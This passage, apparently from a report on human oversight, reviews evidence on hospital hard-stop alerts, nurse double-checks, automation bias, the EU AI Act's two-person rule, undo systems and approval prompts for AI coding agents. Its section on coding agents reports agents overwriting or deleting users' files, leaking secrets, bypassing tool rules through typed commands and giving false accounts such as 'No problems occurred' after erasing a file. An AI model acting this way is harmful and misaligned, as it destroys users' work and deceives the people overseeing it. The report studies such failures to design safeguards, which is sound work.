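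Nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all resident physicians, took part in the trial, which began in August 2006. The researchers assigned half to the new alert and kept the other half under the existing policy, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn of the risk. When a clinician in the alert group ordered one of the two drugs for a patient already taking the other, a window appeared with the message that the system could not process the order. Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organisation, calls this a "nearly hard stop", a block that the clinician can bypass only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

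Clinicians could get past the alert by phoning the pharmacy or by entering in its window that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a type of pneumonia that people with weakened immune systems are prone to. They used the second route for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the alert group, and on 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when an alert would have appeared in the control group. Strom and Schinnar describe the alert group as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure compares adjusted odds. Clinicians reordered the drug 86.5% of the time in the control group and 42.8% of the time in the alert group, a reduction of about half.

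That is still a large effect, though the outcome measure may overstate it. A pharmacist's phone call could easily take more than 10 minutes to change an order, and the change would then not count as a success for the control group. Clinicians in the alert group who phoned the pharmacy to get the drug might also have been counted as giving it up. The measure may also understate the effect, because it counts every alert separately and the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients. A clinician who tried three times before giving up would add two failures and one success. The response was best in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end.

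Every month the researchers also looked for patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted, and found four. One received the antibiotic three days late. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment when that was appropriate. The other two received warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the cases serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether leaving a control group without it was ethical.

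Four patients out of 52 is about one in 13, a high rate for a safeguard that most people would have approved without a test. Whether that rate was too high depends on how many cases of bleeding the alert prevented, which the trial did not measure. The trial showed that a hard stop changes what clinicians order and sometimes blocks a good order, but Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

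### Hard stops and prompts in other hospitals

The same team also tested a milder alert on warfarin and NSAIDs, a family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that clinicians had to answer with a commercial one that only displayed a warning. The alert that required an answer did no better. The two trials covered different drugs, so they are not a clean comparison of soft and hard stops. The result does fit the one for the single click, since in both cases clinicians could clear the prompt without thinking about the order.

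Powers and colleagues reviewed the research on hard stops across hospital software. Of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered, 11 found an improvement, as did half of the studies that measured patients' health. TechTarget, a trade publisher, lists examples from the review, including fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary MRI scans for back pain. Four studies compared a hard stop directly with a soft one, and the hard stop did better in three.

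The review also found 11 studies that reported unintended consequences, such as delayed care, more frequent alerts and clinicians avoiding the part of the software that contained the block. This count is more likely to understate the problem than overstate it, because such effects are easy to miss. The Philadelphia team found its four delays because it looked for them every month, and a study that tracked only prescribing would have reported a clear success.

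*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It singles out two exceptions in patient outcomes, the Philadelphia trial and a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Clinicians in the second study seem to have followed the alert, so the advice may have been the problem. If so, a more effective prompt would make the problem worse, because more clinicians would follow the bad advice.

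*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial published in 2024, suggests that prompts can work when designers use them sparingly. It tested alerts for direct oral anticoagulants, a newer class of drugs against blood clots, with 134 prescribers across 243 patient encounters. Prescribers changed the original order after 83 of the 243 alerts (34.2%). The researchers credit this response to user testing and to restricting the alerts to cases where the recommendations are clear. Some prescribers might have corrected the order without an alert, so the alerts improved at most 34.2% of these orders.

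The pilot also had a measurement problem that could affect any safeguard. When a prescriber corrected an order because of an alert, the software kept only the final version, so the error disappeared from the records. The researchers had to change the software to save the first version too. A robot control system that logs only accepted commands also loses the errors that its safeguards stop.

### Room for exceptions

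The wording of the Philadelphia alert may have contributed to the delays. It prohibited the combination "except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, when clinicians were to phone the pharmacy. For clinicians ordering warfarin, its only instruction was to stop the antibiotic, after which the warfarin order would go through. It gave no instructions for patients who needed both drugs at once. Clinicians could in fact phone the pharmacy about either drug, but someone reading the alert in a hurry would not have learned that. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

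The alert's designers foresaw one specific exception, the prevention of pneumonia, and gave prescribers a quick way to use it on the screen, but they could not foresee the others. Listing more reasons would let more of the good orders through, but a prescriber in a hurry could pick any of them, and a hard stop that is so easy to bypass works like a soft stop.

Phoning a pharmacist avoids that trade-off to some extent, because a person can judge a case that no one anticipated, but the outcome then depends on whether the clinician calls and how quickly someone answers. After the trial the two hospitals kept the pharmacist and dropped the block. An order for both drugs now triggers a call from the pharmacist, who works out with the prescriber whether to change it. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still receive both, in some cases for good reason, as with some HIV patients.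 If the clinician does nothing, the order now goes through as written, whereas under the block the patient went without the drug.

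## Studies of decisions that need more than one person's agreement

The two Philadelphia hospitals came to rely on a second person, the pharmacist who phones the prescriber about a risky pair of drugs. Many other hospital and cockpit procedures, and some laws, also require a second person, on the assumption that one person will catch what another misses. In the model of approvals described earlier, people who judged independently rarely made the same error, but copying removed most of that advantage. The size of the advantage in practice depends on how people behave when they share a decision.

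### Crews who monitor an automated aid

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with individuals doing the same simulated flying task. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Of the 144 students who took part, 96 worked in crews of two and 48 worked alone. Over four flights, they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response and recommended what to do. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

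The aid failed 12 times. Six times it did not announce an event, and a participant who failed to respond made an omission error. The other six times it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a participant who followed the recommendation made a commission error. An operator who approves a system's wrong request makes an error similar to a commission error.

In the crews, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

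Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible of each kind. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either, though the experiment could have missed an advantage of up to about 0.7 errors, given the number of participants and the variation between them. Two people monitoring independently should have done much better. Someone who makes 1.85 omission errors misses about 31% of the unannounced events, so two such people would both miss about 9.5%, or 0.6 of the six events.

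The researchers also tried two ways of making people check the aid's recommendations. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation, and a third were told in training that they must verify each one. Neither measure had a significant effect. Explaining omission and commission errors to participants in advance reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People with this training made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training.

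The participants were students, and a co-pilot with less arithmetic might have noticed more. The NASA report mentions a parallel simulator study with pilots, in which two-person crews still made both kinds of error, but that study did not include pilots working alone for comparison.

### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, from a solution containing 50 milligrams per millilitre. The correct volume is 3.6 millilitres, but the first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and draws up 6.3. In an independent check, a colleague works out the dose from the chart without hearing the first answer, so the two results will differ and expose the error. In what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse shares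 information that can influence the second. If the first nurse says "21 kilos, so 6.3 millilitres", the colleague may redo the arithmetic from 21, find it correct and sign.

Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how nurses checked each dose. A reviewer without that information compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

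| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that nurses double-checked | 93.5% | 26.3% |
| Odds of an error with a double-check, relative to none or an incomplete one | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Where the hospital required a check, only 36 doses (1.0%) received an independent one, and 92.5% received a primed one. Required checks had no significant association with errors (the 95% confidence interval in the table includes 1). Where checks were optional, errors were less likely when nurses chose to have one, and any errors were potentially less serious.

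Chance could easily explain why optional checks appeared to work and required ones did not, because the two confidence intervals overlap so much. Only 231 doses that required a check went without a full one, so the comparison group was small. Nurses also decided when to ask for an optional check, and may have done so when they had more time and were less likely to make errors anyway.

Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, about 64 times as long as the six-second retyping check in the hospital ordering software. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, cite an estimated cost of about £1.3 million a year for one 340-bed hospital.

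Other studies disagree about the benefit of double-checking. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of those three found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, one found no such association, and one reported only how often nurses carried out the checks. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* is more favourable, attributing a 30% lower risk of a patient missing a dose to double-checks. This might be partly because a second person can more easily see whether a dose was given at all than whether the amount was right.

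*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* has the worst results of these studies. Teams treating a simulated child made 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double-check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and still missed the error. With no catches in 29 errors, the true catch rate could be as high as about 10%, but is unlikely to be much higher. Resuscitation is also some of the most hurried work in nursing, so checks on a quiet ward may catch more.

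*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, complicates the common advice to save double-checks for the most dangerous drugs. Units that double-checked only those drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units that did no double-checks did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug, though they should have looked worst if double-checks prevented many errors. The survey counted errors that units reported, so units that take reporting seriously could appear to make more errors, and the comparison did not adjust for other differences between the units.

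### Copying, deference and shared responsibility

A second nurse who starts from the first nurse's mistaken figure of 21 kilograms repeats the error without intending to. Copying is the easiest of the failures to fix in principle, since the second nurse only has to work from the original information, but in practice nurses rarely do. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available second nurse all got in the way. A hospital's records can hide this, because a second signature looks the same whether or not the check was independent.

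Deference is a different problem, because the second person may notice the error and keep quiet. In interviews for Armitage's *Double checking medicines* (2008), hospital staff described deference to authority as one reason that checks fail, along with reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. Zhao and colleagues also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. Having the nurses calculate separately does not solve this unless the junior nurse records an answer before hearing the senior nurse's. Any disagreement is then already recorded, so the junior nurse does not need to raise it as a challenge.

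People may also pay less attention when they know someone else is doing the same check, which psychologists call social loafing or diffusion of responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Suppose one person alone misses 20% of errors. Two people who work independently and stay as attentive would both miss 4%. If sharing the job doubles each person's miss rate to 40%, the pair misses 16%, which removes most of the benefit of adding a second person.

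Diffusion of responsibility would have to be extreme to explain the crew experiment by itself. Crews missed 31% of events, so if the two members had watched independently, each would have had to miss about 56%. More likely, several causes combined. Both members relied on the same aid, the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic, and a co-pilot who did see something still had to tell the pilot, who alone could press the buttons.

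### When a second check is worth having

The usual advice is to make checks independent, but the evidence for this is mostly theoretical. The study by Westbrook and colleagues could not show whether independent checks work better, because only 36 of the 3,563 doses that required one received it. Independent checks were also rare where checking was optional, at 1.7% according to Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter on hospital safety. If the optional checks reduced errors, independence cannot have been the main reason.

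A plausible alternative is that a nurse who asks for a voluntary check often has a particular doubt. A question such as "Does this dose look high for a newborn?" gives the colleague something more definite to think about than the fortieth routine check of a shift. The same reasoning would favour making it easy for operators to consult a colleague when they are unsure, rather than requiring a colleague's signature on every command. However, voluntary checks would not help with errors that the first person never suspects, which compulsory checks are meant to catch.

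Fylan and colleagues are preparing to test a version of this idea in six services across three National Health Service trusts in England. For most medicines, one nurse will normally check alone, without a second signature. Newly qualified and temporary staff can use a "supported single check", in which the nurse prepares the medicine independently and briefly consults a colleague about one element, such as a complex calculation. The study compares each service before and after the change, without a control group. Its main purpose is to find out whether a randomised trial is feasible, so it will not establish whether patients are as safe with one nurse as with two.

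Another reason to keep a second person is to stop hospital staff from stealing controlled drugs such as opioids. With a double-check, a thief needs an accomplice or an inattentive witness. The studies of dosing errors do not measure how well double-checks prevent theft.

### A crowd that steers one person

*Real-time Internet Control of Situated Human Agents* (Pescetelli, Cebrian and Rahwan) describes an event on Halloween night 2018 in which thousands of internet users steered two people around the campus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The platform, BeeMe, randomly assigned each user to one of two crowds. Each crowd watched live video from one of the two people and suggested what that person should do next to solve a science-fiction mystery. A human operator read the suggestions and relayed one command at a time through the person's earpiece. BeeMe had a voting system, but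 users mostly ignored it because the chat was faster.

Both crowds completed all 11 missions in about an hour, with 91 commands for one person and 84 for the other. Completing the missions is weak evidence that the crowds decided well, because the event didn't compare them with a single player.

The operators relied on the crowds' support less than users might have expected. The operator's command was among the crowd's most frequent suggestions for only 36% of actions in one crowd and 22% in the other. The researchers wrote six simple programs to predict the operator's command from the chat. On the crowd held back for testing, one of the best programs matched 31% of all commands, and 84% after the researchers removed commands that had appeared in the chat once or not at all. These figures imply that more than 60% of that operator's commands had appeared there at most once.

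That share may be too high, because the programs compared verbs and nouns and could have missed suggestions worded differently. The operators may have been inattentive, or may have wanted to help the story along. They had good reason to ignore part of the chat, since some users asked the person to undress and others repeated an irrelevant command in capital letters to force it through. A single operator's discretion both protected the person on the ground and overrode the crowd, and the system did not distinguish between these uses.

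The researchers also built a program that could replace the operator. Each time a suggestion appears in the chat, it adds to that command's score

S = Σ 1000 / √(d + 5000),

where d is the time since the message. If d is in milliseconds, a message loses half its weight after 15 seconds. The program can issue the leading command whenever the person is free, or wait until a command's score reaches a threshold.

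The formula counts messages, not people, so a user who posts the same command ten times has ten times the influence. A threshold on this score would have the same weakness as a threshold on robots that an operator recruited, because the people it is meant to restrain can supply the support. Counting each user once would prevent repeat posting, the easiest way to do this, but people could still use several accounts. Also, about the first 40% of the chat after each command often still referred to the previous action, so a fast-moving system could count support for something it had already done.

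### Two operators who share a swarm

Experiments with several operators and one group of robots mostly study how people divide the work, and seldom whether they should have to agree. In the user study in Miyauchi's *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (2024), 26 pairs of people shared 20 simulated robots for ten minutes at a time. Each person led a team of robots to tasks that needed between 1 and 12 robots, while some robots had to form a chain between the two teams to keep them in contact. Partners could send each other robots in one condition but not in the other, where both people had to bring their teams to any task that needed more robots than one team had.

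The second condition works like a two-person rule for large actions, and it had some of the expected drawbacks. Robots travelled about 7% farther on average, and some participants reported skipping large tasks when their partner was far away. Yet the pairs scored no worse overall. They averaged 103 points when they could not send robots and 97 when they could, and the difference was not significant. Participants who could send robots spent time making and answering requests, and then waiting for the robots to arrive.

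Fourteen of the pairs could talk to each other, and the other 12 could only send requests through the screen. Pairs who could talk scored 103 on average, significantly more than the 96 for the others. Joint decisions evidently reduce performance less when the people making them can explain themselves. But conversation is also how a primed check happens, because an approver who has heard the operator's reasons is less independent. Miyauchi measured points, not harmful commands, so the study cannot show which effect would matter more for a safeguard.

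### Two people for a biometric identification

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and its fifth paragraph adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage to a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using such a system may not act on an identification, or base a decision on it, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

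The Act allows an exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In some of these uses, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second person where an error would do the most harm.

The requirement does not apply yet. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the new date for this category of system as 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

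The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but does not make clear whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. Even two people who never speak could make the same error. If the software has picked out someone who closely resembles the suspect, both reviewers will compare the same two pictures and may be fooled by the resemblance. A second reviewer would add more protection by looking at different evidence, such as whether the person was somewhere else at the time, than by checking the same photographs.

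The same article also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In the crew experiment, training people about this bias reduced wrong approvals by about a third compared with the usual training, while adding a second person made no measurable difference. This was one experiment with students, but it supports the less prominent requirement on automation bias better than the requirement for a second person.

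### Second approvals for changes by AI agents

A company can apply the same rule to AI agents by requiring two people to approve an agent's change to software before it takes effect. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared one required approval with two for such changes. The findings on nurses suggest that the value of a second approval would depend largely on what the second reviewer sees. A reviewer who sees a colleague's approval is making a primed check, and may also assume that the colleague read the change carefully. If the change includes the agent's own explanation of why it is correct, both reviewers start from the same explanation, just as both nurses started from the figure of 21 kilograms.

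## Tests of undo in working systems

Undo lets a person judge an AI agent's change after seeing the result, whereas a second approver has to judge it before it happens. Undo works only if the software can still reverse the change, which depends on how engineers built the undo and what the command did.

### How software reverses an action

Suppose an office worker deletes a spreadsheet at 3 p.m. and a minute later emails a confidential price list to the wrong customer.

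Gmail gives users a grace period by waiting before it sends a message. An early version waited five seconds, according to Slate. The version that Google released widely in 2015 allowed up to 30, according to Star Tribune's *Latest e-mail technology can't save us from ourselves* (2015). Slate's writer found that regret tended to set in after about two minutes, but longer delays are unpopular because people dislike slow email. A deletion can be delayed much longer because nobody is waiting for it. The Windows Recycle Bin normally keeps deleted files until someone empties it.

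A snapshot records the state of a whole system at one moment. The storage software can take one quickly because it leaves the existing data in place instead of copying the files. It writes later changes elsewhere, so the old data is still there to restore.

Staging puts every change in a separate holding area. The person or program doing the work sees the files with the changes made, but the originals stay the same until someone accepts, or commits, them.

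The table shows what each of these techniques, or a correcting action afterwards, could do for the office worker.

| Technique | Deleted spreadsheet | Price list sent to the wrong customer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Comes back complete if the worker acts in time | Never leaves if the worker notices within 30 seconds |
| Snapshot from 2 p.m. | Comes back without any changes made after 2 p.m. | Vanishes from the worker's Sent folder, but the customer still has it |
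| Staging | Stays on the disk until someone commits the deletion | Waits as a draft until someone approves it |
| Correcting action | The worker rebuilds it from a colleague's copy, if there is one | The worker asks the customer to delete it |

No technique can retrieve the price list once the customer has received it, because the worker's software controls only the worker's own copy. Staging also works better for files than for messages. An agent can keep working with a staged file as though the change were final, but a staged message gets no reply until it is sent, so any step that needs the reply has to wait.

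### An email server that can rewind

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) describe an undo tool they built for people who run email servers. They cite studies that blame operator error for roughly 20% to 50% of system outages. For example, an operator might set up a spam filter wrongly at 9 a.m. and not discover until noon that the server has been rejecting good mail. Restoring a backup from 8 a.m. would remove the faulty filter but also erase everything users had done since then.

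The tool avoids that loss in three steps. In the rewind step, it restores all stored data, including the operating system, to a point before the error. In the repair step, the operator can change anything, from one setting to the entire email program. In the replay step, the tool sends the repaired server all the requests that users and outside senders made after that point.

Replay works because the tool logs what people asked for rather than what the server did in response. A program between the server and its users intercepts each request and records it as one of 13 types, such as delivering or deleting a message. A message that the faulty filter rejected at 10:15 is therefore still in the log, and the corrected filter can accept it. If the tool had logged the server's results, replay would have repeated the error.

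Replay can also change things that users have already seen. A message that someone has read might disappear because the corrected filter treats it as spam. The tool compares what each user originally saw with what the replay produces, and if something has disappeared or changed, it puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the replay alters its content, the tool can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again whether to delete it.

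Rejected mail needs a grace period as well. A sender who receives a final failure notice may phone the recipient instead, so delivering the message later could cause confusion. The tool therefore sends a provisional notice immediately and usually waits four hours before sending the final one. If the operator repairs the server within that time, the message arrives normally. After the final notice is sent, the tool does not deliver the message.

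Brown and Patterson measured the costs with a simulated load of 10,000 users at the busiest time of day:

| Cost | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Extra time per session | 62 milliseconds for the shortest delivery, 484 for a typical session of reading mail |
| Log size | 0.45 gigabytes a day per 1,000 users |
| Time to rewind | 590 seconds |
| Speed of replay | About 1.3 times the original rate of requests |

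The extra time was less than the one second or so at which people start to find a system unacceptably slow. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold a log of about three weeks of requests from 10,000 users. This estimate leaves out junk data from a software bug, which had more than doubled the log's size in the test.

Undoing half an hour of peak traffic would take about 10 minutes to rewind and 23 to replay, plus repair time. Meanwhile, users could read their mail but not change their mailboxes, and new messages would wait. That is reasonable for an error that affects thousands of people, but not for restoring one person's deleted message. The storage system could also restore a snapshot in about 8 seconds, but this destroyed all later snapshots. Brown and Patterson accepted the slower method so that the operator could reverse the rewind.

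These measurements show that the tool's overhead is acceptable, but not that operators use it well. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later found in a study with human participants that the tool made the email service more dependable, though some of its behaviour needed improvement. Brown and Patterson deliberately left out the problem of unsending email that has already crossed the internet.

### Damage by AI coding agents

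An operator's error on a server and an AI agent's error on a laptop can do similar damage, but the agent may run hundreds of commands in a session nobody watches closely. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 products, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37).

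Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack that would cause harm, and 83 describe a flaw without showing damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then checked the agent's labels. The table covers the 207 reports of harm or attacks. Each row leaves out reports that lacked the relevant information, and one row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

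| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote over files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| How did it respond? | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | No 40%, with substantial effort 29%, easily 31% |

The 40% consists of 23% who lost everything affected and 17% who lost part of it, such as recent work not yet saved in a version history. The figure is probably too high for agent errors in general, because people who lose years of documents have more reason to write about it than people who get a file back with one command. The reports also don't show how many sessions ended without harm.

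Some of the errors were tiny. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but on the command line that character means the user's home directory, so it deleted the whole directory. Another agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. An undo that relied on the agent to report its own errors would have failed in that case, and probably in many of the 68% where the agent carried on.

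Zhong and colleagues also classified the causes, and a report could have more than one. The AI model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, usually by taking an action the user had not intended. The software that runs the model's commands contributed to 218. User review contributed to 105, including 80 in which the agent's actions were approved automatically and 31 in which the request for approval did not make the consequences clear. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` does not show what the script will do to the user's files.

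### Why ordinary protections did not restore the files

The guardrails that Zhong and colleagues compared in six major coding agents all act before damage occurs. They are rules for the agent's built-in file tools, filters that block certain typed commands, and sandboxes that confine a command to certain files. None of them can restore a file. Programmers often restore files with Git, a program that records successive versions of a project, and it made some of the easy recoveries possible.

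Git, however, covers only the project files that the user has asked it to track, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. An undo feature that recorded only the changes made with an agent's built-in tools would miss changes the agent made by typing commands. In 77 reports, typed commands bypassed the rules that applied to the built-in tools. A snapshot of the whole disk would cover everything, but restoring it might also discard work the user had done since.

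### Staging and snapshots in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that combines staging with a snapshot after every command. Its name refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking for approval. YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS makes a copy for the agent to edit. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent's later commands but keeps the original on the disk.

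After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, and marks that point in a log. The agent can return to any earlier mark. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes too, so the agent can reverse a mistaken undo and the user can see what the agent discarded. The agent cannot commit its own changes. At the end of the session, the user reviews those that remain and commits or rejects them.

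Staging can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS still uses prompts, mainly for actions that can't be reversed. Before the agent reads certain files, YoloFS names the file and asks the user for permission, and it refuses if nobody answers in time. The user can make the answer a permanent rule for that file or folder.

In a test based on real programming work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary file system, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. The 2003 email tool took minutes to rewind, mainly because it had to copy old files back into place, whereas YoloFS only has to change which versions the agent sees.

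### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

To test whether agents would use undo, Zhong and colleagues gave them 11 small projects in which a routine command also did damage. For example, a command to package a program also deleted its source code. In some tasks the agent could find the damaging step by reading one short script, but in others the step was behind several linked scripts or inside a compiled program that the agent could not easily read.

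Copilot and Claude Code without YoloFS each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user for permission in all 11 because its sandbox had blocked the command. The researchers did not count this as a success, since the request did not mention the damage.

With YoloFS, Claude Code detected the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one, a tool meant to check code for errors deleted two files. The agent wrote that this was "unusual for a linting tool" and restored the earlier state. The researchers had not told Claude Code to look for damage.

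In the other three tasks, the damage looked like something the command was supposed to do, and Claude Code accepted it. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent treated as a normal part of deployment. In another, an installation script replaced the user's settings with standard ones, and the agent judged the new settings safe. In the last, a repair tool reset two settings files, and the agent thought these changes were the intended repairs.

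Staging still helped because the original files stayed on the disk until the user reviewed the changes. The user may know something the agent can't, such as that the old settings took a week to get right. The test included no people, so it shows that users could have rejected the changes, but not that they would have. The projects contained 10 to 41 lines of code, and a list of two or three changed files is easy to check. After a session like the Linux test, with more than 100,000 files to commit, nobody could check every file, and a deleted settings file could easily go unnoticed.

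The test compared Claude Code alone with Claude Code using YoloFS, which added both a list of changes and a way to reverse them. The results therefore cannot show how much the list would have achieved by itself, perhaps by prompting the agent to warn the user.

### Interruptions on routine tasks

The researchers then gave the agents 112 simple tasks, such as reading, moving or deleting a single file, and counted how often an agent needed the user's permission to continue.

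| Agent | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Most of the reduction in requests came from work inside the project folder, where Claude Code made 0.8 requests per task without YoloFS and none with it. For files elsewhere on the computer, it made 1.1 without YoloFS and 0.9 with it. Codex made as few requests as YoloFS by letting the agent change project files freely inside a sandbox, but it didn't stage the changes for review.

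The count leaves out the final review. If the user reviewed the changes after every task, YoloFS would need up to 1.4 actions per task, more than Claude Code alone. YoloFS therefore reduces the number of actions only if one review covers many commands, which also makes the list of changes longer and harder to check. An automated program replaced the user and allowed every request, so the test did not measure whether people would make better decisions with fewer requests.

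### Does undo make people careless?

An operator who knows that a command is reversible might think less before giving it, and undo would then cause some of the errors it repairs. Psychologists have compared reversible and irreversible decisions, but have mostly measured how people feel afterwards.

In the best-known study, *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), 64 Harvard students learned to print their own photographs. Each student made two prints and gave one away. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while the others had to make a final choice. Students who couldn't swap came to like the print they had kept more than students who could swap did, even though only one student asked to swap. Other students, who were asked to predict how they would feel, did not expect the chance to swap to make a difference.

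Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that students making a final choice may have chosen more carefully. That would support the worry that undo makes people careless, but the instructions could also explain the difference. The experimenter told only these students to take their time because they could not change their minds.

In a second experiment, students chose between two art posters and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange the one they had picked, so the option to exchange could not have affected how carefully they chose. Again, those who could not exchange their poster came to like it more. Reversibility can therefore affect satisfaction without affecting the choice, but this experiment did not test whether people choose less carefully when they know they can change their minds. In a third experiment, 66% of 89 students said they would prefer the version that allowed an exchange.

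Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people who are stuck with a choice look for its good points, while people who can still change it keep looking for its faults. Looking for faults may make someone less happy with a poster, but it could be useful in an operator, since undo works only if somebody notices the error. An operator who has given a command that can't be undone might also be slower to accept evidence that it was wrong. No one in these experiments had to detect an error, so both possibilities are untested.

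Later experiments suggest that undo may distract people rather than make them careless. *Keeping one's options open* (2011) reports that ideas related to a decision stay more active in people's minds while they can still change it. In a second experiment, people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory available and felt more regret. An operator with four robot collectives and several "abandon" commands that can still be cancelled might therefore have less attention for the next decision. However, Gilbert and Ebert's students reported thinking about their prints about equally often whether or not they could swap them.

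*How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014) proposes that reversible decisions strengthen the motivation to avoid bad outcomes more than the motivation to achieve good ones. If so, people with an undo button might be more cautious. *Having second thoughts* (2013) points out that people often leave a decision unchanged when they could revise it, so an undo button may go unused even when it would help.

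These studies cover personal choices with no wrong answer, such as which photograph to keep, and their main findings are about satisfaction, regret and memory. They do not show that undo makes people careless. A direct test would give people the same task with and without undo and count the errors in their first attempts.

In one task of the YoloFS test, undo may have changed how an AI agent behaved. Without YoloFS, Claude Code examined the compiled program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it ran the program, saw the damage and undid it. Since this was a single task, the difference may just reflect variation between runs.

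How much carelessness would matter depends on how reliably the undo works. In the earlier cost model, an error costs 1,000 and a successful undo reduces that to 20. An undo that works nine times in ten is worthwhile unless it makes errors more than eight times as common, while one that works one time in ten stops being worthwhile once errors become about 11% more common.

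## Logs, surveys and interviews on how people answer approval prompts

Undo cannot reverse every action, so many AI agents ask their user for approval before acting. Asking helps only if the user refuses harmful requests. Companies can easily count how often people approve, but an approval in a log seldom shows whether the action was harmful.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for either number, so the difference could come from the users, the commands or the method of counting. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but a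 plan covers a whole job in ordinary language and offers more to object to than a single command does.

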